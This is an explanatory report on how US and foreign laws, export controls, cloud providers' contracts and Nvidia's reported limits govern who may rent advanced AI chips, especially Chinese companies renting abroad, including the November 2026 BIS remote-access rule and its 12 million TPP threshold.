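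The operator had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to repeat the assessment each time the customer returned for that much computing, and keep the records for seven years. It also had to be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. These requirements applied to both American and foreign customers.

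Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it concentrated on the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. That objection did not concern the clause on clusters. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no equivalent clause.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, has tried two approaches. His draft bill of January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, would have required providers to check the identity of foreign customers and to tell the intelligence agencies when a customer was linked to a "specified foreign entity", a category borrowed from tax law. The draft has no bill number, so he may never have introduced it.

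According to its title, the purpose was to find out whether such entities were using US data centres to train AI models. But under the text, Commerce was to ban a customer only for hacking or preparing to hack. A Chinese company that trained an ordinary chatbot would have appeared in a report but kept its account.

In June 2026 Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, announced a much milder bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which was introduced on 30 June as H.R. 9546. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) explains that current law generally forbids providers from giving customers' records to the government. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it reports a customer it suspects of working for a foreign adversary. The bill would let companies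 voluntarily report such customers to Commerce.

The two sponsors describe the bill differently. In the same press release, Moolenaar says that it "will require" cloud companies to verify who their users are, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* repeats this. Gottheimer's account is almost certainly right, because the official title in the U.S. House of Representatives record refers only to "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government".

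Voluntary reporting would help a provider that already had suspicions, but it would do little about a provider that had never asked who its customers were. Providers may also lose income by reporting a large customer. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Identity laws in other countries

China already has the kind of general duty that the United States has been discussing. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud providers to ask users for their real identity and refuse anyone who does not give it. The same law covers internet access, server hosting and domain names. These rules help the police trace fraudsters and also people who criticise the government. They do not depend on the size of a calculation, and they do not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia from a Malaysian provider.

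India's rules are closer to the KYC model. In April 2022 its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud providers and sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record their customers' validated names and addresses, who owns each customer, and why the customer wants the service. They must keep these records for at least five years. Neither the 2024 US rule nor the Cloud Security Act requires providers to ask why a customer wants the service.

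Several VPN companies left India rather than comply. One of them, ExpressVPN, removed its servers from the country but kept serving Indian customers from Singapore and Britain. This is a mild example of what the American commenters had predicted. VPN companies sell privacy, and they can move a few servers much more easily than a cloud provider can move a billion-dollar data centre.

The European Union mainly regulates how cloud providers protect their own systems. Its NIS2 directive requires them to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The directive also requires domain name registries to verify who registers a name, but it doesn't require cloud providers to verify who rents their machines. The AI Act imposes duties on those who develop and use AI, not on those who rent out the chips. British network security law takes a similar approach.

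Laws in Southeast Asia, the most important region for the offshore rental of AI chips, also focus on security and reliability. Malaysia has licensed cloud providers since 2022, and Singapore extended its cybersecurity law to major cloud providers and data centres in 2024. Neither created a general duty to find out who owns a customer. The checks on a Chinese developer renting in Johor therefore depend largely on the provider's own policy and on the conditions attached to the chips. Washington has begun to use such conditions. Under a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, for example, the buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

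## What does US export law now require of those who rent out chips?

Since 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre has needed a US licence if the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. For almost 18 years before that, the US government held that renting out computing power was not an export.

### Why export controls did not cover renting

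Export rules traditionally deal with things that cross a border. BIS counts sending hardware or software abroad as an export, as well as letting people in other countries download software. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. BIS also took the view that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use a program on its American server, as long as they could not download the program or obtain its code.

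The opinions made little difference to AI until October 2022, when BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies that could no longer import these chips could still rent them and use them remotely.

BIS tightened the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send the chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent was based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, number more than 20 and include China, Iran and North Korea. The rule blocked purchases through foreign subsidiaries but not rentals from foreign companies.

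### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the guidance of May 2026

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country group. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes one of its main tools, a ceiling on the chips a country could accumulate from 2025 to 2027. The ceiling was 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chips' peak speed, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. A government that promised to protect the chips could get up to twice as much.

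Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not say what it would contain.

BIS relaxed one restriction in January 2026. Until then, it had applied a "presumption of denial" to licences for sending advanced AI chips to China, meaning it refused them unless there was a strong reason not to. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an independent American laboratory, and safeguards against unauthorised remote use. The exporter must also provide a list of remote users.

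This change applied only to chips shipped directly from the United States to China or Macau. According to the Federal Register, the presumption of denial stayed in place for chips sent on from other countries and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting an H200 for its data centre in Shanghai than for its data centre in Malaysia.

Neither of these rules covered a Chinese company that only rented chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The bill then went to the Senate.

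The AI Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 restriction into a worldwide licensing system, which BIS then stopped enforcing. This caused confusion over whether Chinese groups could buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the 2023 restriction still applied. Genuine data centre operators could keep using chips they already had, but only "until further notice".

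### Who needs a licence now

The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, controls the supply of chips to data centres rather than the act of logging in. This lets BIS use the powers it already has over goods. A supplier needs a licence when all of the following are true:

- It is exporting advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology, or is passing them on from one foreign owner or use to another.
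- They will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power, directly or through intermediaries.
- That computing power is for companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or companies whose ultimate parent is based there.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this when it makes the transaction.

BIS considers each application case by case. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.

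The rule can bind a Malaysian company because US export controls cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and they continue to apply when the first buyer resells the chips. Normally, a foreign-made product can fall outside the controls if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster points out that this exception does not apply here, so the controls still apply when the chips are put into a foreign-made server.

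If a data centre starts renting out more than the threshold to Chinese companies after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence for the change of use.

Suppose a Singaporean company buys 2,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a firm whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. Those 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. At 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, it would not need one for this reason. If the company first rents everything to a Japanese customer and gives 1,000 chips to the Chinese-owned firm two years later, it has to get the licence itself. (The shipment to Malaysia now needs a licence in any case, for a separate reason explained below.)

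The rule does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, since nobody has exported those chips. A Chinese developer may therefore face fewer obstacles to renting 1,000 chips in Virginia than in Johor, Malaysia, although an American provider could refuse the business for its own reasons. Wiley Rein thinks BIS has considerably narrowed its old position on cloud computing but has not abandoned it.

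### "Knowledge" and the ultimate parent

In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. Officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately ignores the facts or avoids learning them. A server maker that sees billions of dollars in deposits arrive from an Alibaba subsidiary cannot claim ignorance just because the contract doesn't mention Alibaba. But a supplier that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies has probably not broken the rule.

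The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. This goes further than the licence test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based. A start-up in Singapore with a Chinese shareholder might need closer checks, but it would not trigger the licence requirement unless it or its ultimate parent were headquartered in China.

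The ultimate-parent test would cover Apex Enterprise Solutions. The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 might not have connected the company to Alibaba. A front company with no formal tie to China is still hard to detect, because it has no Chinese parent for the supplier to find.

The rule also applies when chips are rented through intermediaries. If a data centre rents to a neocloud that rents to Alibaba, the data centre is providing indirect access, so it has to find out who its customers' customers are. Providers have often treated this as someone else's responsibility.

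### How large is 12 million TPP?

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, but each number is twice as long, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from making a chip look weaker by quoting its speed for longer numbers.

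An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can provide up to 757 of them to Chinese companies without exceeding the threshold of 12 million. Together, these have a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. The limit is lower for newer chips, such as Nvidia's B200. It does about 4.5 × 10^15 such operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000 and a limit of about 333 chips.

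The table shows how long two training runs would take on a cluster at the threshold, and the cost of renting 758 H100s for that long at $2.50 per chip-hour. The smaller run is the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and the larger is the size of the EU's threshold.

| Training run | At 20% of peak | At 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 127 days, $5.8 million | 64 days, $2.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 386 days, $17.5 million | 193 days, $8.8 million |

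The 20% column is more realistic. DeepSeek-V3's training achieved about 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak, and a run using only 16-bit numbers would need to reach 80% of the 16-bit peak to match the right-hand column.

BIS says that the rule will keep data centres from supplying these customers with computing power that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". Whether 12 million TPP is low enough depends on which models count as advanced. A model the size of GPT-5 would take about seven years to train at 20% of peak, so nobody will train one on a cluster this small. But a Chinese company could train another DeepSeek-V3 in about four months without anyone needing a licence for the data centre's Chinese customers. It could match the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much stronger model from 2026, in five and a half months. The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute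 but lets it run for as long as it likes, and better algorithms will make the same cluster more useful every year.

A small cluster is even more useful for running finished models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits on three machines with eight H100s each, so a customer with 757 chips could run about 30 copies. That would probably be plenty for a research institute or a military planning office, though not enough for a popular chatbot. The threshold is also far too high to affect small purchases like the $28,000 Shenzhen University spent on an AWS account.

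The rule is therefore best understood as a limit on large commercial rentals. It covers the clusters of 8,000 or more chips that Moonshot sought in Europe. Even if those chips were H100s, they would total about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold. A Chinese developer that had to stay below the threshold would train more slowly and try fewer ideas than its American competitors, but could still produce capable models.

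BIS could have set the threshold lower. If it were 1.2 million TPP, or 75 H100s, a customer staying below it would need more than three years to train another DeepSeek-V3. But data centres would then have to investigate many more customers, including university groups and small companies.

### Several customers and linked data centres

The total can depend on whether a data centre has to add different customers' computing together. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) describes the threshold as computing access for "a company", while BIS's own summary refers to "companies". Suppose three unrelated Chinese firms each rent 300 H100s in the same building. Each uses 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they use 14.2 million, which is the total a cautious operator would count.

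Data centres in different places count as one if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster takes to mean networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. The firm advises companies with several sites to work out whether BIS might treat those sites as one, and to consider keeping the computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

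How the definition applies is less clear when a customer rents from two unrelated providers and uses its own software to make the sites work together. The providers have not linked their data centres and may not know about the arrangement. Low-communication training makes this technically possible, and the definition may need revision if the practice becomes common. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the way BIS adds up chips key subjects for public comment.

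### Recommender systems and the 90-day period

A data centre can provide any amount of computing power for commercial recommender systems, which BIS does not consider a comparable security threat. According to EconoTimes, this exemption applies only if the customer uses the computing power for nothing else and the required reports are filed.

The word "exclusively" matters because recommender systems run on the same chips as language models. ByteDance, for example, needs computing both to recommend videos on TikTok and to train chatbots. If it used even a small part of an exempt cluster for a chatbot, the whole cluster would no longer meet the condition. Workload classification would help little, because current classifiers mostly try to tell training from other work. Telling one kind of AI model from another in a busy commercial data centre is harder, and nobody seems to have tested it at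 this scale.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, the end of a 90-day period, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues to serve them without one will "face future export restrictions".

In the 90 days before the deadline, a customer with 8,000 H100s running at 20% of peak could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. A shorter period would have prevented more training but might have cut off customers before BIS could consider any applications. A separate 30-day exception covers certain shipments that were already on their way.

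### Five countries with extra restrictions

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers chips there to be at higher than normal risk of diversion. This requirement applies whoever the data centre's customers are, and it has no 12 million TPP minimum. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

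The restriction on the five countries exempts companies based in the United States and foreign companies with an American ultimate parent, provided that the exporter or whoever else makes the transaction reports it. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft could therefore get chips for its own Malaysian data centre without a licence. But the exemption applies only to this restriction, so the data-centre rule would still require a licence if Microsoft used those chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

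US licensing rules give American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia. A Malaysian company that has never had a Chinese customer must wait for a licence to buy the same chips. BIS may have good reasons to trust American companies more, because it can inspect their records and take them to court more easily. Still, a company that loses a contract while waiting for its licence may see the rules as protection for its American competitors.

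BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips, and that companies involved in evasion could go on the Entity List. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers and formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Objections and support

BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the department cited its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that issuing the rule as "interim final" let it skip much of the usual process. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, so the most detailed industry objections are probably still to come.

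BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of its existing ones, but Morrison Foerster considers the agency's claims about earlier rentals to Chinese companies open to challenge. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has a strong argument that it acted in good faith. That argument would not help an operator that had also supplied the chips to a Chinese-owned buyer without the licence required since 2023.

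The affected governments have been cautious. Singapore's government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its ministries began talking to affected companies and US officials about how legitimate businesses could still get chips. On 18 November, CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that the two governments would continue to work on this. Singapore seems to be seeking easier terms for trusted companies rather than challenging the rule.

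Malaysia pointed to its own controls, which since July 2025 have required permits for powerful American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. Its trade ministry was checking whether the chips brought in by Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed subsidiary, had been lawfully re-exported. Such permits can help detect smuggling, but they do not apply when a customer in Beijing uses a chip that stays in Johor.

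Both countries have a lot to lose. Garekar (2026) warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data centre boom. That is far from certain, because the New York Times found links to Chinese customers or owners at only about a third of the region's large data centres, so most may have other business. How quickly BIS grants licences to those companies will probably matter more than the loss of Chinese tenants.

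Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expects companies in the region to find it "progressively harder" to work with both the United States and China until they have to choose. According to EconoTimes, which quotes him, the rule sets conditions for particular shipments and uses but does not require every company to leave the Chinese market. A Malaysian provider may still decide that a Chinese customer is not worth the extra paperwork and the risk of losing access to Nvidia's chips.

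Supporters can point to the scale of potential remote access. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) gives the ranges as 680,000 to 1.46 million for 2026 and 1.97 million to 3.91 million for 2027. These are estimates of potential access, and BIS has published no figure, but even the lowest is almost 900 times the new threshold. The vote on the Remote Access Security Act also shows support for the aim from both parties. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for action against remote access two months before the rule came out.

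### Can BIS enforce it?

A threshold of 758 H100s makes enforcement easier in one respect, because that many chips cost about $38 million at $50,000 each, and suppliers do not sell them by accident or to anonymous customers. BIS could examine a few dozen large data centres with links to China one by one, whereas a provider with a million small accounts has to automate its checks.

The investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024 and led to a blacklisting only in November 2026, which suggests how slow this work can be. Checking who uses a chip may be harder than checking where it is. An inspector who finds 10,000 chips in the right building still has to find out who logged in to them, and the contracts may name only a reseller.

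Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS has not published evidence for each of the five countries or explained how it will judge whether the rule is working. Both objections are fair, since without a count of diverted chips, BIS cannot easily show that the extra licences reduced diversion. The article also raises the question of whether better enforcement of the old restrictions might have achieved as much. It might have for smuggling, but it could not have for renting, because most renting was lawful.

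The rule is also unusual because other parts of the government wrote it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication, The Next Web. This does not make the rule invalid, but BIS staff now have to explain and enforce a complicated text they did not write.

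The main threat to a foreign data centre is losing its supply of new chips. Prosecutors in the United States may struggle to reach its managers, but BIS can tell American suppliers to stop selling to it. A neocloud that plans to buy each new generation of Nvidia chips cannot risk that. An operator that already has all the chips it wants, or intends to close in two years, has much less to fear, though the supplier could still refuse to repair its machines or update its software.

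### What Congress may add

The Remote Access Security Act would give these restrictions a clearer legal basis by letting BIS control remote access itself. BIS now controls rentals indirectly, through the export of chips and later changes in their use, and a court might decide that some of this goes beyond the 2018 Act. The bill could also let BIS restrict rentals of chips that never left the United States. It would not impose a particular limit, so BIS would still have to write the rules.

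As of early December 2026, the Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill. The bill, like the Cloud Security Act, will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

The other possibility is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes and to which members often attach unrelated measures. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. In November the negotiations also covered the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in sales of advanced chips to China. That bill mainly concerns sales, so it would not replace a law on remote access. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) that on 3 December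 members were still weighing stricter chip controls and seeking President Trump's approval.

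## What do cloud providers and chip sellers check in practice?

No US law generally requires cloud providers to identify their customers, and the export rule of November 2026 covers only large rentals to Chinese companies. Otherwise, providers mostly decide for themselves what to forbid and whom to check. They forbid many uses in their contracts but promise few checks, and they often act only after an alarm or a complaint.

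### What the contracts forbid

Amazon, Microsoft and Google ban much the same uses, with some differences over cryptocurrency mining and weapons. AWS lists six kinds of banned use in its Acceptable Use Policy, dated July 2021. AWS bans mining separately in its Service Terms, last updated in May 2026. Microsoft allowed mining with prior approval in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft bans cryptocurrency mining on Azure without pre-approval* (2022), but its current policy has no such exception.

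| Use | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency | Banned | Banned | Banned without written approval |
| Attacking other people's computers | Banned | Banned | Banned as illegal activity |
| Making or operating weapons | Not named | Not named | Banned as a high-risk activity |
| Breaking export law | Banned as illegal activity | Banned as illegal activity | Banned by name |
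| Getting round usage limits | No false statements in requests for higher limits | Banned for APIs | Banned, including by opening extra accounts |

None of the three bans code-breaking as such, though cracking stolen passwords to enter other people's accounts would break the rules on illegal activity.

Google's 2025 terms of service contain the clearest ban on weapons work. They prohibit any activity in which the use or failure of the service could foreseeably cause death or injury, and they list making and operating weapons as examples. These standard terms do not apply to customers who have signed a separate agreement, as a defence ministry probably would. Microsoft's terms cover only failures. They require customers to design their systems so that an outage does not endanger anyone, which would not rule out running a weapons simulation. AWS bans the promotion of violence but does not mention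 weapons.

Google kept its ban on breaking export law when it revised its terms in September 2026, according to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to contracts. The clause prohibits only what the law prohibits, so until November 2026 it would not have stopped most Chinese companies from renting AI chips, which was generally lawful.

### What a customer has to show first

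Providers describe some checks in their own documents. Others are very likely, but can only be inferred from the law or the size of the deal.

| Check | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|
| Payment method | Stated. A customer normally needs one to open an account. |
| Name and contact details | Stated. AWS requires accurate details but does not promise to verify them. |
| Quota request | Stated. A new account may start with no AI chips at all. |
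| Approval for mining | Stated, by Google only. |
| Company papers | Inferred. None of the three lists them as a general condition. |
| Sales contract | Inferred for large clusters, which a customer can rarely get through a website. |
| Sanctions screening | Inferred. US sanctions bind all three companies, but their general terms describe no screening. |

AWS requires customers to tell the truth when they ask for higher limits, but this would not have stopped Charles Parks, who mined cryptocurrency through invented companies. He would have broken the contract and still received the machines. AWS can also ask customers for information to verify that they are complying with the contract, but someone has to become suspicious first.

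Google's more practical defence is to bill more often when it sees signs of fraud or a risk of non-payment. Parks ran up an average of about $440,000 a month, so his first unpaid bill would have been around $100,000 if Google had billed him weekly. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Google also gave itself the right in September 2026 to charge for a full month when a customer acts dishonestly or tries to get round usage limits. That may deter a real business, but someone who never intended to pay can ignore the larger bill.

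Neoclouds are harder to compare. Crusoe, for example, uses quotas as AWS does, but large rentals depend on private contracts. Outsiders rarely learn what the neocloud checked before it signed. The scale of Megaspeed's dealings with Alibaba became public only because Reuters saw internal records.

### What happens after an alarm

Google uses algorithms to flag suspicious projects, according to its *Policy violations FAQ*. It emails the owner to explain the problem, and the owner can appeal by describing what the project does and giving a business reason for it. An employee usually answers within two business days. But under the 2025 terms, Google may suspend a customer who has not fixed a breach of its acceptable-use policy within 24 hours of being told to. An innocent customer could therefore lose access to its machines before anyone has read the appeal. Google describes mistaken flags as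 extremely rare but gives no figure.

Google can suspend a customer at once for some breaches, including unapproved cryptocurrency mining, getting round quotas and breaking export law, or if it suspects an intruder. In 2021 it sent a suspension notice to a user whose machine had a single virtual processor. In the notice, which Kumar (2021) posted in *Violation of our Free Terms of Service by mining cryptocurrency from VM*, Google wrote that mining is "often an indication of the use of fraudulent accounts". Mining rarely covers full cloud prices, so a miner is quite likely to be stealing the computing time, which helps explain why providers ban mining.

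AWS normally gives customers two business days to remove prohibited material before it removes the material itself or suspends the service. It can act without notice if the material is illegal or threatens its systems. The $770 fine-tuning run described earlier takes 38 hours on eight chips, so a customer could start it after receiving the notice and finish it within the two days.

Microsoft promises to give reasonable notice before suspending a service, except in urgent cases, and to suspend no more of it than necessary. It can also slow down access for customers who exceed the published limits. Google can end a standard cloud contract with 30 days' notice and without giving a reason, so it can drop a customer it distrusts without proving misuse.

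None of the three providers promises in its acceptable-use policy to report misuse to the authorities. US law generally prevents providers from volunteering customers' records to the government. The proposed Cloud Security Act is meant to solve this problem. A provider can still hand over records under a court order, or sue the customer, as Microsoft did over stolen access to its AI models.

No one seems to have published totals of accounts closed for misusing computing power. Microsoft's figure of 750 million fraudulent accounts refers to accounts that one criminal business created, largely for uses such as spam and phishing. It does not measure how many customers Microsoft caught running forbidden calculations.

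### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In one prominent case, Microsoft cut off a government customer whose identity it had known all along. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud for mass surveillance. The unit had stored and processed huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Amnesty International describes a system that could replay and analyse millions of civilian calls.

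Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and said its standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Its general list of banned uses does not currently mention surveillance, so the company may have been relying on its ban on violating other people's rights, or on another document.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained that the reviewers looked only at the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the customer's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, with evidence about the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

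On 25 September, 50 days after the report, Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. The company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the review remained open.

Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by then. According to the Guardian's follow-up report, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have transferred them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

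On 10 October, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups published a letter urging Microsoft to go further and suspend any business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. The digital rights group EFF called Microsoft's decision a positive step but complained that Amazon had not acknowledged a request from EFF.

The case mainly concerned storage and AI services rather than a single large calculation, but it shows how little a provider may learn from the records it already has. Microsoft knew who the customer was, how much storage it used and in which country. None of this was suspicious, because a defence ministry has many ordinary reasons to store a lot of data. The records became useful only when journalists told Microsoft what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources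 had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Google's terms give it more scope to investigate, allowing it to review a customer's applications, data and projects if it suspects a breach of its acceptable-use policy. Such a review might have settled the question faster, whereas a know-your-customer check would not have helped. But reviews would also worry honest customers, and Google can start one only if it already suspects a breach.

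Relying on outsiders works best when many people know about a project and some of them object to it. Three news organisations investigated a military surveillance system, but nobody is likely to investigate a stranger who spends $770 altering an AI model.

### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

Chip sellers have power over neoclouds, which cannot grow without new chips. On 3 November 2026, about two weeks before the US rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The limit applied worldwide but only to new contracts, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Nvidia's sales staff told cloud companies about the limit by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report at the time.

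Later reports describe the limit as a refusal to supply any company that rents more than half of its GPUs to Chinese companies. The two versions can give different results. A neocloud might rent 600 older chips to Chinese customers at $2.50 an hour and 400 newer ones to other customers at $7 an hour. Chinese customers would use 60% of its chips but provide 35% of its income.

Some companies that sell Nvidia's chips then went further. On 26 November, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that sellers had told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies (summarized in Stan, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

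The table compares these limits with the US rule for neoclouds that have a single overseas data centre filled with H100s. It shows how many chips each neocloud could rent to Chinese companies.

| Size of neocloud | US rule, without a licence for Chinese customers | Nvidia's reported limit | Sellers' reported condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 757 | 490 | 0 |
| 10,000 chips | 757 | 4,900 | 0 |
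| 50,000 chips | 757 | 24,500 | 0 |

When Nvidia set its limit, the limit was stricter than the law for almost everyone, because the law did not yet restrict such rentals. Since 19 November, it has been stricter only for neoclouds with fewer than about 1,545 H100s. The sellers' condition is stricter than the law for neoclouds of every size, and it appears to make no exception for recommender systems, which the US rule exempts.

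### Why sellers go further than the law

A private company can usually refuse a sale without having to show that it would be illegal. While demand for AI chips exceeds supply, a seller loses little by refusing one buyer, because another will buy the chips.

A complete ban on Chinese customers is also easier to apply. Under the US rule, a supplier may have to add up the chips that several Chinese customers use across linked buildings, and decide whether a customer's ultimate parent is in China. A seller with such a ban still has to identify Chinese customers, but does not have to count their chips.

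Sellers also have reason to fear legal trouble. Earlier in 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China. Renting out chips is not smuggling, but a seller may decide that the profit on one order is not worth the risk of an investigation.

Nvidia has unusual influence over neoclouds because it helps finance them. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens Nvidia to a central bank for these companies. A neocloud that ignores Nvidia's wishes could lose both its chips and its financial support.

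Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) reports that it was unclear how binding the limit was. Because the limit is unwritten, a neocloud cannot be sure how Nvidia treats, say, a Singaporean company with a large Chinese shareholder, and it has no formal way to appeal. BIS, by contrast, had to publish its rule and is accepting comments on it.

### Who objects

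A Singapore company told the Financial Times that Nvidia's limit would be hard to meet because there were too few non-Chinese customers outside the United States. It added that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business", according to a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The evidence so far only partly supports this. Thousands of Nvidia B300 chips, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, went up for sale after the US rule took effect, and Asian data centres began looking for American customers. But rental prices for the B300 fell by only about 7% in a month. Other customers therefore seem willing to rent the chips at a slightly lower price, although a few weeks is too short to be sure. Finding new customers will be harder for a data centre in Johor that one Chinese company had reserved for years than for a provider with hundreds of tenants.

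China's government objects on grounds of fairness. When asked about Nvidia's limit, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the report but hoped for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from every country. China has also threatened countermeasures against the US rule.

Nvidia has mixed interests. It argues that the United States needs cloud providers around the world to build on American technology, and it sells fewer chips when those providers have fewer customers. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the US rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia may have hoped that a voluntary limit of 49% would persuade Washington not to impose a tighter one, but a tighter limit followed within two weeks.

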